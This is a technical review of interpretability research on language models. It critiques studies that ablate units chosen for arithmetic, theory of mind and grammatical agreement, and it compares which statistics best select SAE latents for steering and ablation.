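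Jamaa and colleagues repeated the arithmetic and theory-of-mind tests on a larger scale, with 11 language models and five vision-language models (which also accept images) of 3 to 90 billion parameters. They set to zero either the top 1% of each model's units, the bottom 1% or a random 1%, which they drew 15 times per model. They used three benchmarks for theory of mind and three for mathematics, two of which include images.

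Ablating the top units did not lower scores significantly more than the control ablations did. On MATH, ablating the bottom units lowered scores significantly more than ablating the top or random units. The localizers also did not separate arithmetic from theory of mind. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the top arithmetic units lowered scores more than ablating the top theory-of-mind units.

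Jamaa and colleagues call the result for the bottom units unexpected because they describe these units as the least active during the task. But the paper's appendix defines them as the units with the lowest t-values, and its formula for t keeps the sign, so the lowest values are the most negative. In the arithmetic localizer, units with these values are reliably more active on easy problems than on hard ones. Unit E, with a t of −42, would be a bottom unit, even though you can tell the condition from its value almost every time. A unit with no preference has a t near zero and would rank in the middle.

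So the bottom units also distinguish the conditions, but in the opposite direction. A unit that is more active on "7 + 15" than on "151 + 192" may well help with both, since both are arithmetic. The damage on MATH therefore doesn't show that a model depends on units with no role in the task.

The sign of a unit's t-value may not be meaningful, because Jamaa and colleagues' formula uses signed activations, and the sign of a residual-stream coordinate is arbitrary in the language models they tested. Flipping the sign of one coordinate everywhere, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave every output the same but reverse the sign of the unit's t-value, moving a unit in the top 1% to the bottom 1%. If their code follows the formula, the top and bottom groups are two halves of the same set of selective units. If it uses absolute activations, as AlKhamissi and colleagues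 did, the bottom units are those with larger absolute activations in the control condition.

Prompt length could explain why removing the bottom units did so much damage. Some tokenizers, including Qwen2.5's, give every digit its own token, which makes the hard problems longer. A coordinate with a massive activation at the first token would then have a lower average on the hard problems, which could give it a strongly negative t. (If the activation were negative, the coordinate would be a top unit instead.) Zeroing such a coordinate can cripple a model on any task. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by leaving the first token out of the averages and checking whether the same units still rank last.

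The paper's other two findings don't depend on the bottom units. Removing the top units still did no more harm than removing random ones, and removing the arithmetic units still harmed theory-of-mind performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. But the first finding is a failure to detect a difference, and the tests could have missed a moderate effect. With 11 models, a paired t-test reaches significance only if the average difference between two ablations is at least 0.67 times its standard deviation across models. With the five vision-language models, the average difference must be at least 1.24 times its standard deviation.

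The studies' different scoring methods add some noise. Jamaa and colleagues had each model write the letter of its answer, while AlKhamissi and colleagues checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. If a damaged model still gives the correct answer the highest probability but no longer writes a single letter, the first method would mark it wrong and the second would mark it right.

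### Units for individual grammatical rules

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025; ACL 2026) applied the localizer to much narrower targets. BLiMP contains 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. For each phenomenon, the researchers used 500 pairs to find the top 1% of units, again by Welch's t on activation sizes at the last token. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other 500 pairs. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, across seven models and all 67 phenomena.

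| Ablation | Top units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% of units, set to a mean value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Removing the top 0.5% or 1% of units did around five times as much damage as removing random ones, but at 5% it did only 1.2 times as much. The ranking therefore finds a small group of units that matter more than most, but its advantage nearly disappears once the group is large enough that removing random units also does serious damage.

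The effect also varied widely between models. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but only 0.8 in DeepSeek. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average fall would be 3.9 points instead of 7.6.

Mean ablation, in the last row of the table, is a weak check on the zeroing results because the two procedures were almost the same in five of the seven models. Mean ablation normally replaces each unit's value with that unit's own average, but the paper describes giving every ablated unit a single average taken over all units in all layers. In those five models, this average was within about 0.0001 of zero, which is consistent with the correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between their mean-ablation and zeroing results. Ablating random units did more damage with mean ablation (5.82 points) than with zeroing (1.68 points), and the near-zero averages suggest that most of this difference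 came from the other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma.

The rankings were very stable. Depending on the phenomenon, 63% to 95% of the units in the top 1% from one half of the sentence pairs were also in the top 1% from the other half. When the researchers assigned the labels at random to grammatical sentences, the overlap fell to 1%, the level expected by chance. But across the 67 phenomena, the overlap did not predict the damage from ablation, with a correlation of 0.16 that was not significant.

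The study's main claim is that different kinds of agreement share units. The top units for one kind overlapped by 15% to 23% with those for other kinds, but by only 6% to 8% with those for other grammatical phenomena. As another control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another that kept the sentence grammatical, and looked for units that responded to the change. These units overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, which is less than the overlap among kinds of agreement but more than the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

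Two of these studies tested GPT2-XL on BLiMP after ablating 1% of its units. Ablating AlKhamissi and colleagues' general language units lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Ablating the units that the agreement study chose separately for each phenomenon apparently lowered it by 4.1 points, if the paper lists its results in the same order as its models. That would mean removing the units from the less specific contrast did about twice as much damage. As with the arithmetic units and theory of mind, removing the units chosen for a task doesn't necessarily impair it the most.

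### Why the results differ

These studies agree more than they seem to, because Jamaa and colleagues did not test language, where the localizer worked best, and AlKhamissi and colleagues had already found mixed results for the other two abilities. The remaining question is why the same procedure works better for some abilities than for others.

| Contrast | Inputs per condition | Value used | Effect of ablating the top 1% |
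|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and non-words | 240 | Last token | Much worse than random in all 10 models |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 500 | Last token | Worse than random on average, but varies by model |
| Hard and easy arithmetic | 100 | Average over tokens | Specific effect in 3 of 10 models; not confirmed by Jamaa and colleagues |
| False beliefs and outdated records | 10 | Average over tokens | Specific effect in 4 of 10 models; not confirmed by Jamaa and colleagues |

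Ten stories per condition are too few to rank so many units well. If most units had no true difference between conditions, a unit with a true d of 0.8 would rank in the top 1% only about a quarter of the time with 10 inputs per condition, but almost always with 100. The arithmetic localizer had 100 and did no better, so a larger sample isn't enough on its own.

The arithmetic contrast may have little to do with mental effort. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' example, the prompt includes the answer, so the model can read "151 + 192" and "343" without adding anything. The top units may just respond to three-digit numbers, which would not make them important for geometry. The theory-of-mind example prompts also include the answers, and only the target stories need to involve people. Jamaa and colleagues recommend using a wider range of problems and stories and keeping only the units that respond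 in several contrasts. The agreement study had the closest match between the inputs used to choose units and those used to test them, because both were the same kinds of sentences.

The two more successful localizers used the last token, and the two less successful ones averaged over all tokens. Since no ability was tested both ways, the effect of pooling is confounded with task difficulty.

All of these studies ranked units by Welch's t, so that choice alone can't explain why their results differ. Switching to Cohen's d wouldn't change the ranking, because the conditions were the same size. Using signed activations instead of their absolute values would change it, and may be one difference between Jamaa and colleagues' method and the other two.

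Zeroing a residual-stream coordinate after layer 20 erases everything the earlier layers added to it, whether or not it was related to the task. The agreement study examined attention and feed-forward outputs separately and found that agreement mostly involved feed-forward units, while several long-distance phenomena mostly involved attention. A residual-stream coordinate combines both kinds of output.

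The random units used as a control come from all layers and often have small activations, while the top units may cluster in a few layers. Some of the extra damage from removing the top units could come from their location or the size of their activations, so a fairer control would match both. The number of random draws also matters if a few coordinates are critical to everything the model does. In a model with 32 layers, a random 1% of units includes any given coordinate in at least one layer 28% of the time. Three draws would all miss it 38% of the time, and 15 draws would all miss it less than 1% of the time. A random 5% would include it 81% of the time, which may be partly why random ablation did so much damage at that level.

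Units chosen for a different ability are a better control than random units. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used this control with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They wrote each problem in two slightly different versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each task, they ranked feed-forward neurons by attribution score and selected the top 0.1%. They then replaced those neurons' values with their values from the other version of the problem and measured how much accuracy fell on the other 45 tasks.

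| Neurons chosen for | Fall on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Scores fell by an average of 25.9 points when the removed neurons came from a task of the same kind, and by 2.5 points when they came from a task of a different kind. The first average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 same-kind pairs. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, but removing its neurons still lowered scores on social tasks four times as much as on other tasks. Jamaa and colleagues did not find this separation.

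The type of ablation may exaggerate the separation. Neurons that process language probably have almost the same values on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so swapping those values would do little harm even if the model needed the neurons to read the problem. But Han and colleagues report similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their mean, so the swapping is unlikely to explain the whole separation.

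Large models therefore seem to have units that matter more for social reasoning than for other tasks, and the earlier localizers may have missed them. But Han and colleagues changed the score, unit type, inputs, ablation and model size all at once, so their success doesn't show that Welch's t caused the earlier attempts to fail.

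## Which statistics find the components that change behavior when edited?

The localizer studies all ranked units by Welch's t, so their ablations can't show whether another statistic would have found better units. A few studies of SAE latents have compared statistics by editing the latents each selected. No activation-based statistic was best in every model. Gradient-based scores predicted the effects of small edits far better than activation-based statistics did, though they also fail in some cases.

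### Steering with four different selections

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* chose latents in four ways: by the difference in average activation, by the difference in firing rate, by both (keeping only latents that appeared on both lists), and by mutual information. For each selection, the researchers added up the latents' directions, weighting each by its average activation and subtracting those that were more active on the control texts. They added this sum to the model's activations.

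The experiments covered three tasks. In the sentiment task, the model had to continue a movie review in a positive tone, and GPT-4o-mini graded the tone. In the detoxification task, it had to continue prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and an automated classifier checked the result. In the knowledge-conflict task, it had to answer from a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training. The table shows success rates in percent.

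| Task and model | No steering | Difference in averages | Difference in firing rate | Both | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 38.2 | 59.7 | 47.4 | 45.1 | 65.6 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-2-2B | 38.5 | 46.9 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B | – | 60.8 | 59.2 | 56.7 | 67.2 |
| Detoxification, Llama-2-7B | 62.8 | 80.8 | 73.1 | 72.3 | 76.6 |
| Detoxification, Gemma-2-2B | 62.5 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
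| Detoxification, Gemma-3-12B | – | 71.0 | 73.6 | 70.9 | 75.2 |
| Knowledge conflicts, Llama-2-7B | 38.1 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 70.0 | 69.7 |
| Knowledge conflicts, Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 59.8 |
| Knowledge conflicts, Gemma-3-12B | – | 63.0 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 61.3 |

On sentiment, the statistics rank in exactly the opposite order in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. Gemma-3-12B has the same order as Llama-2-7B, so model family doesn't explain the reversal. The best and worst selections differed by 20.5 points on sentiment in Llama-2-7B, but by less than 2 points on knowledge conflicts in every model. Sentiment results varied by about 1 point between repeated runs, so the 5.6-point gap between the best and worst selections in Gemma-2-2B is probably real, but the gap between the middle two could be noise.

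The 80.8% for detoxification in Llama-2-7B should be treated with caution. When the researchers selected more latents by difference in averages, the model stopped producing meaningful text, and meaningless text isn't toxic, so they limited this selection to 100 latents. Selecting by difference in averages also favors latents with large activations. Those activations are the weights in the steering vector, so the vector is probably longer and changes the model's activations more. The result may therefore come partly from a larger edit rather than a better choice of latents. Giving all four vectors the same length would separate the two effects. The researchers also chose the number of latents separately for each statistic, based on how well it had steered in an earlier sweep, so the table compares each statistic at or near its best number of latents.

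That sweep covered lists of 100 to 1,500 latents. As the lists grew, success usually rose quickly, then levelled off or fell, which suggests that many lower-ranked latents either didn't help or reduced success.

### When partly random lists do better

The same researchers tested the ranking on lists of 100 latents. They kept the top 50, replaced the other 50 with a random draw from roughly the next 100 in the ranking, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these partly random lists steered the model better than the original top 100.

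Some random lists beat the top 100, but this is weaker evidence against the ranking than it sounds. About half of the 50 random latents in each list would normally come from the top 100, so a typical random list shared 75 of its 100 latents with that list. The best of 32 random lists would also be expected to beat their average by about two standard deviations. Some could therefore win even if the ranking were better than chance at ordering these latents. The test shows that the top 100 isn't the best possible list, but finding a better one would require retesting the winning lists on new prompts.

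A rule based on similarity worked better. It works down the ranking and adds each latent together with the candidates whose directions are closest to its own, giving these neighbors less weight. The reasoning is that an SAE often splits one concept into several similar latents, and only some of them score highly. The rule raised success in 35 of 36 comparisons, usually by less than 2 points. In a separate detoxification test, replacing the neighbors with random candidates removed the benefit.

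In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected 300 latents that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then discarded any that barely changed the model's output when activated artificially. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, only 75 of the 300 passed, while in Llama-3.1-8B all 300 did. So how reliably a high rank by firing rate indicated an effect on the output depended on the model.

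Khan and colleagues then measured the steering strength each remaining latent needed to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents with many close neighbors needed less. The Spearman correlation between neighbor density and required strength was −0.55 in that layer of Gemma-2-9B but only about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that adding one latent's direction also partly activates its neighbors. They did not test randomly chosen latents, so the study can't show how much ranking by firing rate helped.

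### One statistic for prediction and another for steering

Some researchers choose a statistic according to how they will use the component. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B that, at the last token of the prompt, distinguish programming problems the model solves from those it fails. They used the latents with the highest t-statistics to predict whether the code would work, and the latents with the largest differences in firing rate to steer the model. They reasoned that prediction needs a graded signal, while steering needs a latent that is either on or off.

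Their t-statistic unusually takes the averages and standard deviations over only the inputs on which a latent fires, but uses the total number of inputs as the sample size. If a latent fires on 4% of inputs in both conditions, its t-value is five times too large, which favors rare latents. The winning latents had t-values of 5.1 and 5.7. Even with the correct formula, the highest t-value from noise alone would typically be about 4.6 among roughly 400,000 latents.

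The latent chosen to predict incorrect code had an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that were wrong, with recall, the share of wrong programs that were flagged. Because the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, calling every program incorrect would score about 0.824. Tahimic and Cheng nevertheless describe the latent's score as reliable error detection. The latent chosen to predict correct code scored only 0.504, but calling every program correct would score 0.460. Only this supposedly unreliable predictor did better than giving every program the same label. Both latents had an AUROC of about 0.6.

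Steering with the latent for correct code fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. These percentages fit 11 of 272 incorrect programs and 17 of 116 correct ones, so the edit left the model with about six fewer working programs. Steering with the latent for incorrect code needed about ten times the steering strength and made the model repeat the character "8".

Ablation had a clearer effect. Preventing the model from writing the correct-code direction into the residual stream broke 83.6% of the working programs, compared with 19.0% for a control latent. The damaged outputs were often just comments or empty strings, so the model may need this direction to write any code, correct or not.

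The study didn't steer with the latents that had the highest t-statistics or predict with those that had the largest firing-rate differences. Its only control was a layer 1 latent that did not distinguish the conditions, while the two steering latents came from layers 16 and 25. The results therefore give no reason to prefer firing rate to t for choosing latents to steer. Comparing the two statistics would require steering and predicting with both kinds of latent, at matched layers and with edits of equal size.

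### Why observations don't determine the effect of an edit

A direction can separate two conditions without having much effect when added to the activations. In the knowledge-conflict task, steering Gemma-2-2B with the direction of a linear probe trained to distinguish the conditions raised success only from 41.1% to 42.4%. Steering with the difference between the two conditions' average activations raised it to 60.3%, slightly more than steering with any of the four selections of latents.

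Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a mathematical reason for such failures. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, x and y. Two prompts produce activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. The rest of the model could compute x, x + 100y or x − 100y, since all three fit both prompts. Any statistic calculated from these activations and outputs has the same value in all three cases. But adding 0.1 to y would have no effect in the first case, raise the output by 10 in the second and lower it by 10 in the third.

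The general result concerns an edit's first-order effect, the attribution score for that particular edit averaged over prompts. It relies on four main assumptions:

- The edit adds something to the activations at one layer, and the later layers then compute as usual. The part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place.
- The output used to calculate the statistic is the same output that the edit is meant to change, apart from rescaling and random noise.
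- The output changes smoothly as the activations change.
- If some function is a possible description of the later layers, then so is that function plus any linear term.

If the average edit is not a linear combination of the differences between activations on the observed prompts, the observations are compatible with a first-order effect of any size and either sign. The proof adds a linear term that is zero on every observed prompt but changes the output when the edit moves the activations, as 100y did above. This result applies to correlations, differences in averages, rank tests and probe coefficients.

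The result depends heavily on the last assumption. A real model is one fixed function, and a researcher who has its weights can calculate the gradient and rule out the alternatives. The result therefore limits what researchers can establish from activations and outputs alone.

The answer also depends on how varied the prompts are, since the differences among n prompts span at most n − 1 dimensions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length, because otherwise a probe would mostly detect differences in answers and lengths. The groups had at most 11 prompts, so the observed differences spanned at most 10 dimensions, while the models have 768 to 4,096 dimensions at each token. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed dimensions. This argument would not apply to a dataset large and varied enough to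 span every dimension. Even then, statistics computed on one latent at a time could mislead, as a second result shows.

### Three reasons a prediction can go wrong

A contrast statistic ranks latents but doesn't predict how much an edit will change the output. A linear probe does. If the output rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of a latent across prompts, the probe predicts that adding two units will raise the output by 1. Guo and colleagues split the gap between this prediction and the attribution into three parts:

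predicted change = v · b

attribution = average of (Δ · g)

gap = v · (b − ḡ) + (v − ū) · ḡ − average of ((Δ − ū) · (g − ḡ))

Here Δ is the change that the edit makes to the activations on one prompt, g is the gradient of the output on that prompt, and ū and ḡ are their respective averages. The slope b comes from regressing the output on all the activations together. The pattern v is the change in all the activations that usually accompanies the edit's change in the latent. The formula is exact because multiplying out its three parts leaves the predicted change minus the attribution.

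The first part is the difference between a slope across prompts and the model's average local slope. The second arises because other activations usually change along with the latent, while the edit changes only the latent. The third arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. The third part is zero for steering with a fixed vector, but not for ablation, which removes more from prompts where the latent is more active.

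Guo and colleagues give a small example of each error. The last column here adds the average effect that the edit would actually have.

| Activations across prompts | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| x and y are always equal | y | Add 1 to x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

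In the second row, the probe assigns x an effect that comes from y. An ordinary contrast would have the same problem with two latents that fire together. In the third row, the probe's prediction for the ablation happens to be exactly right, while the attribution is twice as large as it should be because the gradient shrinks as x approaches zero. When the two predictions differ, the only way to tell which is wrong is to make the edit.

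### Predictions compared with real edits

Guo and colleagues made such edits in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE for each model. The 11 tasks included naming capital cities, completing simple sums and identifying the last letter of a word. The researchers used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to test them, and measured the log-probability each model gave the correct answer.

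The researchers drew many of their latents from a shortlist made with FDFI, a measure of importance that allows for correlations between latents. In one example, FDFI's ranking was a poor guide to the effects of edits. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first changed this to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd changed it to 0.403, even though the second edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

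The first test used small steering edits, of a quarter of a standard deviation, on latents with large probe coefficients. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 combinations of latent and task. The typical probe coefficient was 130 to 400 times too large, and 21% to 50% of the coefficients, depending on the model, had the opposite sign to the attribution. But a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change, and these edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so the result mainly confirms that the gradients were calculated correctly and that the probes were a poor guide.

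Ablating one latent at a time was a harder test, because it removes the latent's whole activation.

| Model | Gradient had the right sign | Probe had the right sign | Reduction in average error with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 97% |

The probe got the sign of the effect wrong more than half the time, usually because it predicted no change, which counted as a wrong sign. It read only the last token of the prompt, while the ablation removed the latent from every token except the first, so the probe predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive on the last token. Probes that averaged over all tokens rarely had this problem, but they still overestimated the attribution, and their sign differed from the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases.

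Ablation also showed why the third part of the gap, the link between a latent's activation and the model's sensitivity, matters. This link contributed more to the attribution than the two averages did for 17% to 52% of latents, depending on the model. This is more likely for latents that rarely fire, because an activation that is usually zero varies a lot relative to its average.

### Which sets had the largest effects?

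The experiment that comes closest to testing the choice of contrast statistic used sets of up to 10 latents. For each task, Guo and colleagues selected a set using four fifths of the test prompts and ablated it on the rest, except that the FDFI scores came from the original selection prompts. The difference in averages and the rank test both compared the third of prompts where the model gave the right answer the highest probability with the third where that probability was lowest. The rank test was Mann–Whitney, which uses the same pair count as AUROC. The table covers 28 combinations of model and task and gives effects in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

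| Selected by | Average size of effect | Cases in which the attribution set had a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1.07 | – |
| FDFI | 0.58 | 23 of 28 |
| Difference in averages, ignoring sign | 0.35 | 24 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.14 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 28 of 28 |

Among the simple activation statistics, the difference in averages picked sets with about two and a half times the effect of the rank test's sets. It beat the rank test in all four models and correlation in three. A likely reason is that it favors latents with large activations, and zeroing those makes a larger edit. Similarly, Antverg and Belinkov found that the difference in averages was the most effective of their methods for editing neurons.

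Attribution did better on average, but its advantage varied between models and was largest in Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, the sets chosen by difference in averages had slightly larger effects than the attribution sets, and the FDFI sets had larger effects still. When the researchers allowed for variation between tasks, they could not rule out that FDFI and attribution were equally good overall.

The attribution sets also had an advantage because the researchers chose each one to maximize the sum of its predicted effects in one direction. The effects of the latents in a set therefore tended to have the same sign. The other rules ranked latents individually, so positive and negative effects within a set could cancel. A fairer test would add a sign to each of the other scores and build those sets the same way.

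A larger effect isn't always better. The measure was the probability of the right answer, and editing a set of components may change that probability a lot by damaging the model generally. To steer a model toward positive reviews, for example, a researcher would need to compute attributions for that output and check the quality of the text.

### When separation does predict steering

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found, however, that a standardized difference in activations predicted how well steering worked across 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the behavior and personality of AI assistants. One set tests for short-term thinking by offering a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week.

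For each set, Braun filled in each of the two answers to 250 questions and recorded the activations at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The steering vector was the average activation with the answer that showed the behavior, minus the average with the other answer. Braun then measured each activation's position along this vector and calculated d′ between the positions for the two answers. Because the two groups were the same size, d′ equals the absolute value of Cohen's d. Behaviors with a higher d′ were easier to steer on 500 new questions, and the relationship was statistically significant. Braun measured steering success by how far steering moved the model's preference between the two answers and how often it moved the preference the wrong way.

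This doesn't contradict the result for latents, because the comparison is different. Braun calculated one score for each behavior and asked which of 36 behaviors would respond to steering, but didn't rank the model's components for any single behavior. A high d′ along the whole vector also doesn't mean that the coordinates or latents with the highest individual d produce the vector's effect.

The non-identification result also requires an edit that lies partly outside the directions the data cover, as the direction of a single latent usually does, at least when there are few prompts. A vector made by subtracting two averages is a combination of the observed activation differences, so at the token where Braun recorded those differences, it lies entirely within the directions the data cover.

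Part of the relationship may also come from the size of the edit. The two averages differ along the steering vector by the vector's length, so d′ is the size of the edit divided by a standard deviation. The more steerable behaviors did have larger activation differences. Steering with vectors of equal length would show how much of the relationship remains. Length would not easily explain fewer wrong-way effects, because doubling a small edit doubles its effect on each question without changing the effect's direction.

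Braun calculated d′ on the same activations that defined the vector, which makes d′ too high. If the 4,096 coordinates were independent noise with equal variances, 250 examples per condition would give a d′ of about 5.7 even with no real difference between the conditions. Real activations are correlated, so the inflation is probably much smaller, and it may be similar for all 36 behaviors. Calculating d′ on held-out questions would remove the inflation.

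### Large edits and redundant components

Gradient attribution becomes less reliable as edits get larger. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the latent with the largest steering response per unit of change ranked first on each of three scores. Choosing a latent at random would have been right about three times.

| Size of the edit | Attribution | FDFI | Probe coefficient |
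|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Twice the maximum | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 |

At five times the maximum activation, attribution did little better than chance. For most of the latents on the FDFI shortlist, the response differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. Researchers often steer this hard, so they need to test a ranking at the strength they plan to use.

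Attribution also estimates the effect of a set of edits by adding up their individual effects, which ignores any interaction between them. The clearest case is redundant components. Suppose the output is min(u + v, 1), and components u and v are both 1. Removing either leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The gradient for each is zero because the output is already at its maximum, and ablating one component at a time also gives zero, so neither method would find them. A contrast of activations could find both if they were more active on target inputs.

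Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Eswar and colleagues compared, would give each component in this example a score of 0.5. The method averages the gradient as both components rise together from 0 to 1, and the gradient is 1 for the first half of that path and 0 for the second. Ablating pairs of components would also reveal the redundancy, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components, reaching 499,500 pairs for 1,000 components.

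Backup components, like those that partly compensated for the missing name movers in GPT-2 small, can cause the opposite error. If a backup responds only when the damage is large, the gradient at the original activations doesn't include that response. The gradient then overestimates the effect of removing the main component, even though that component normally performs the function.
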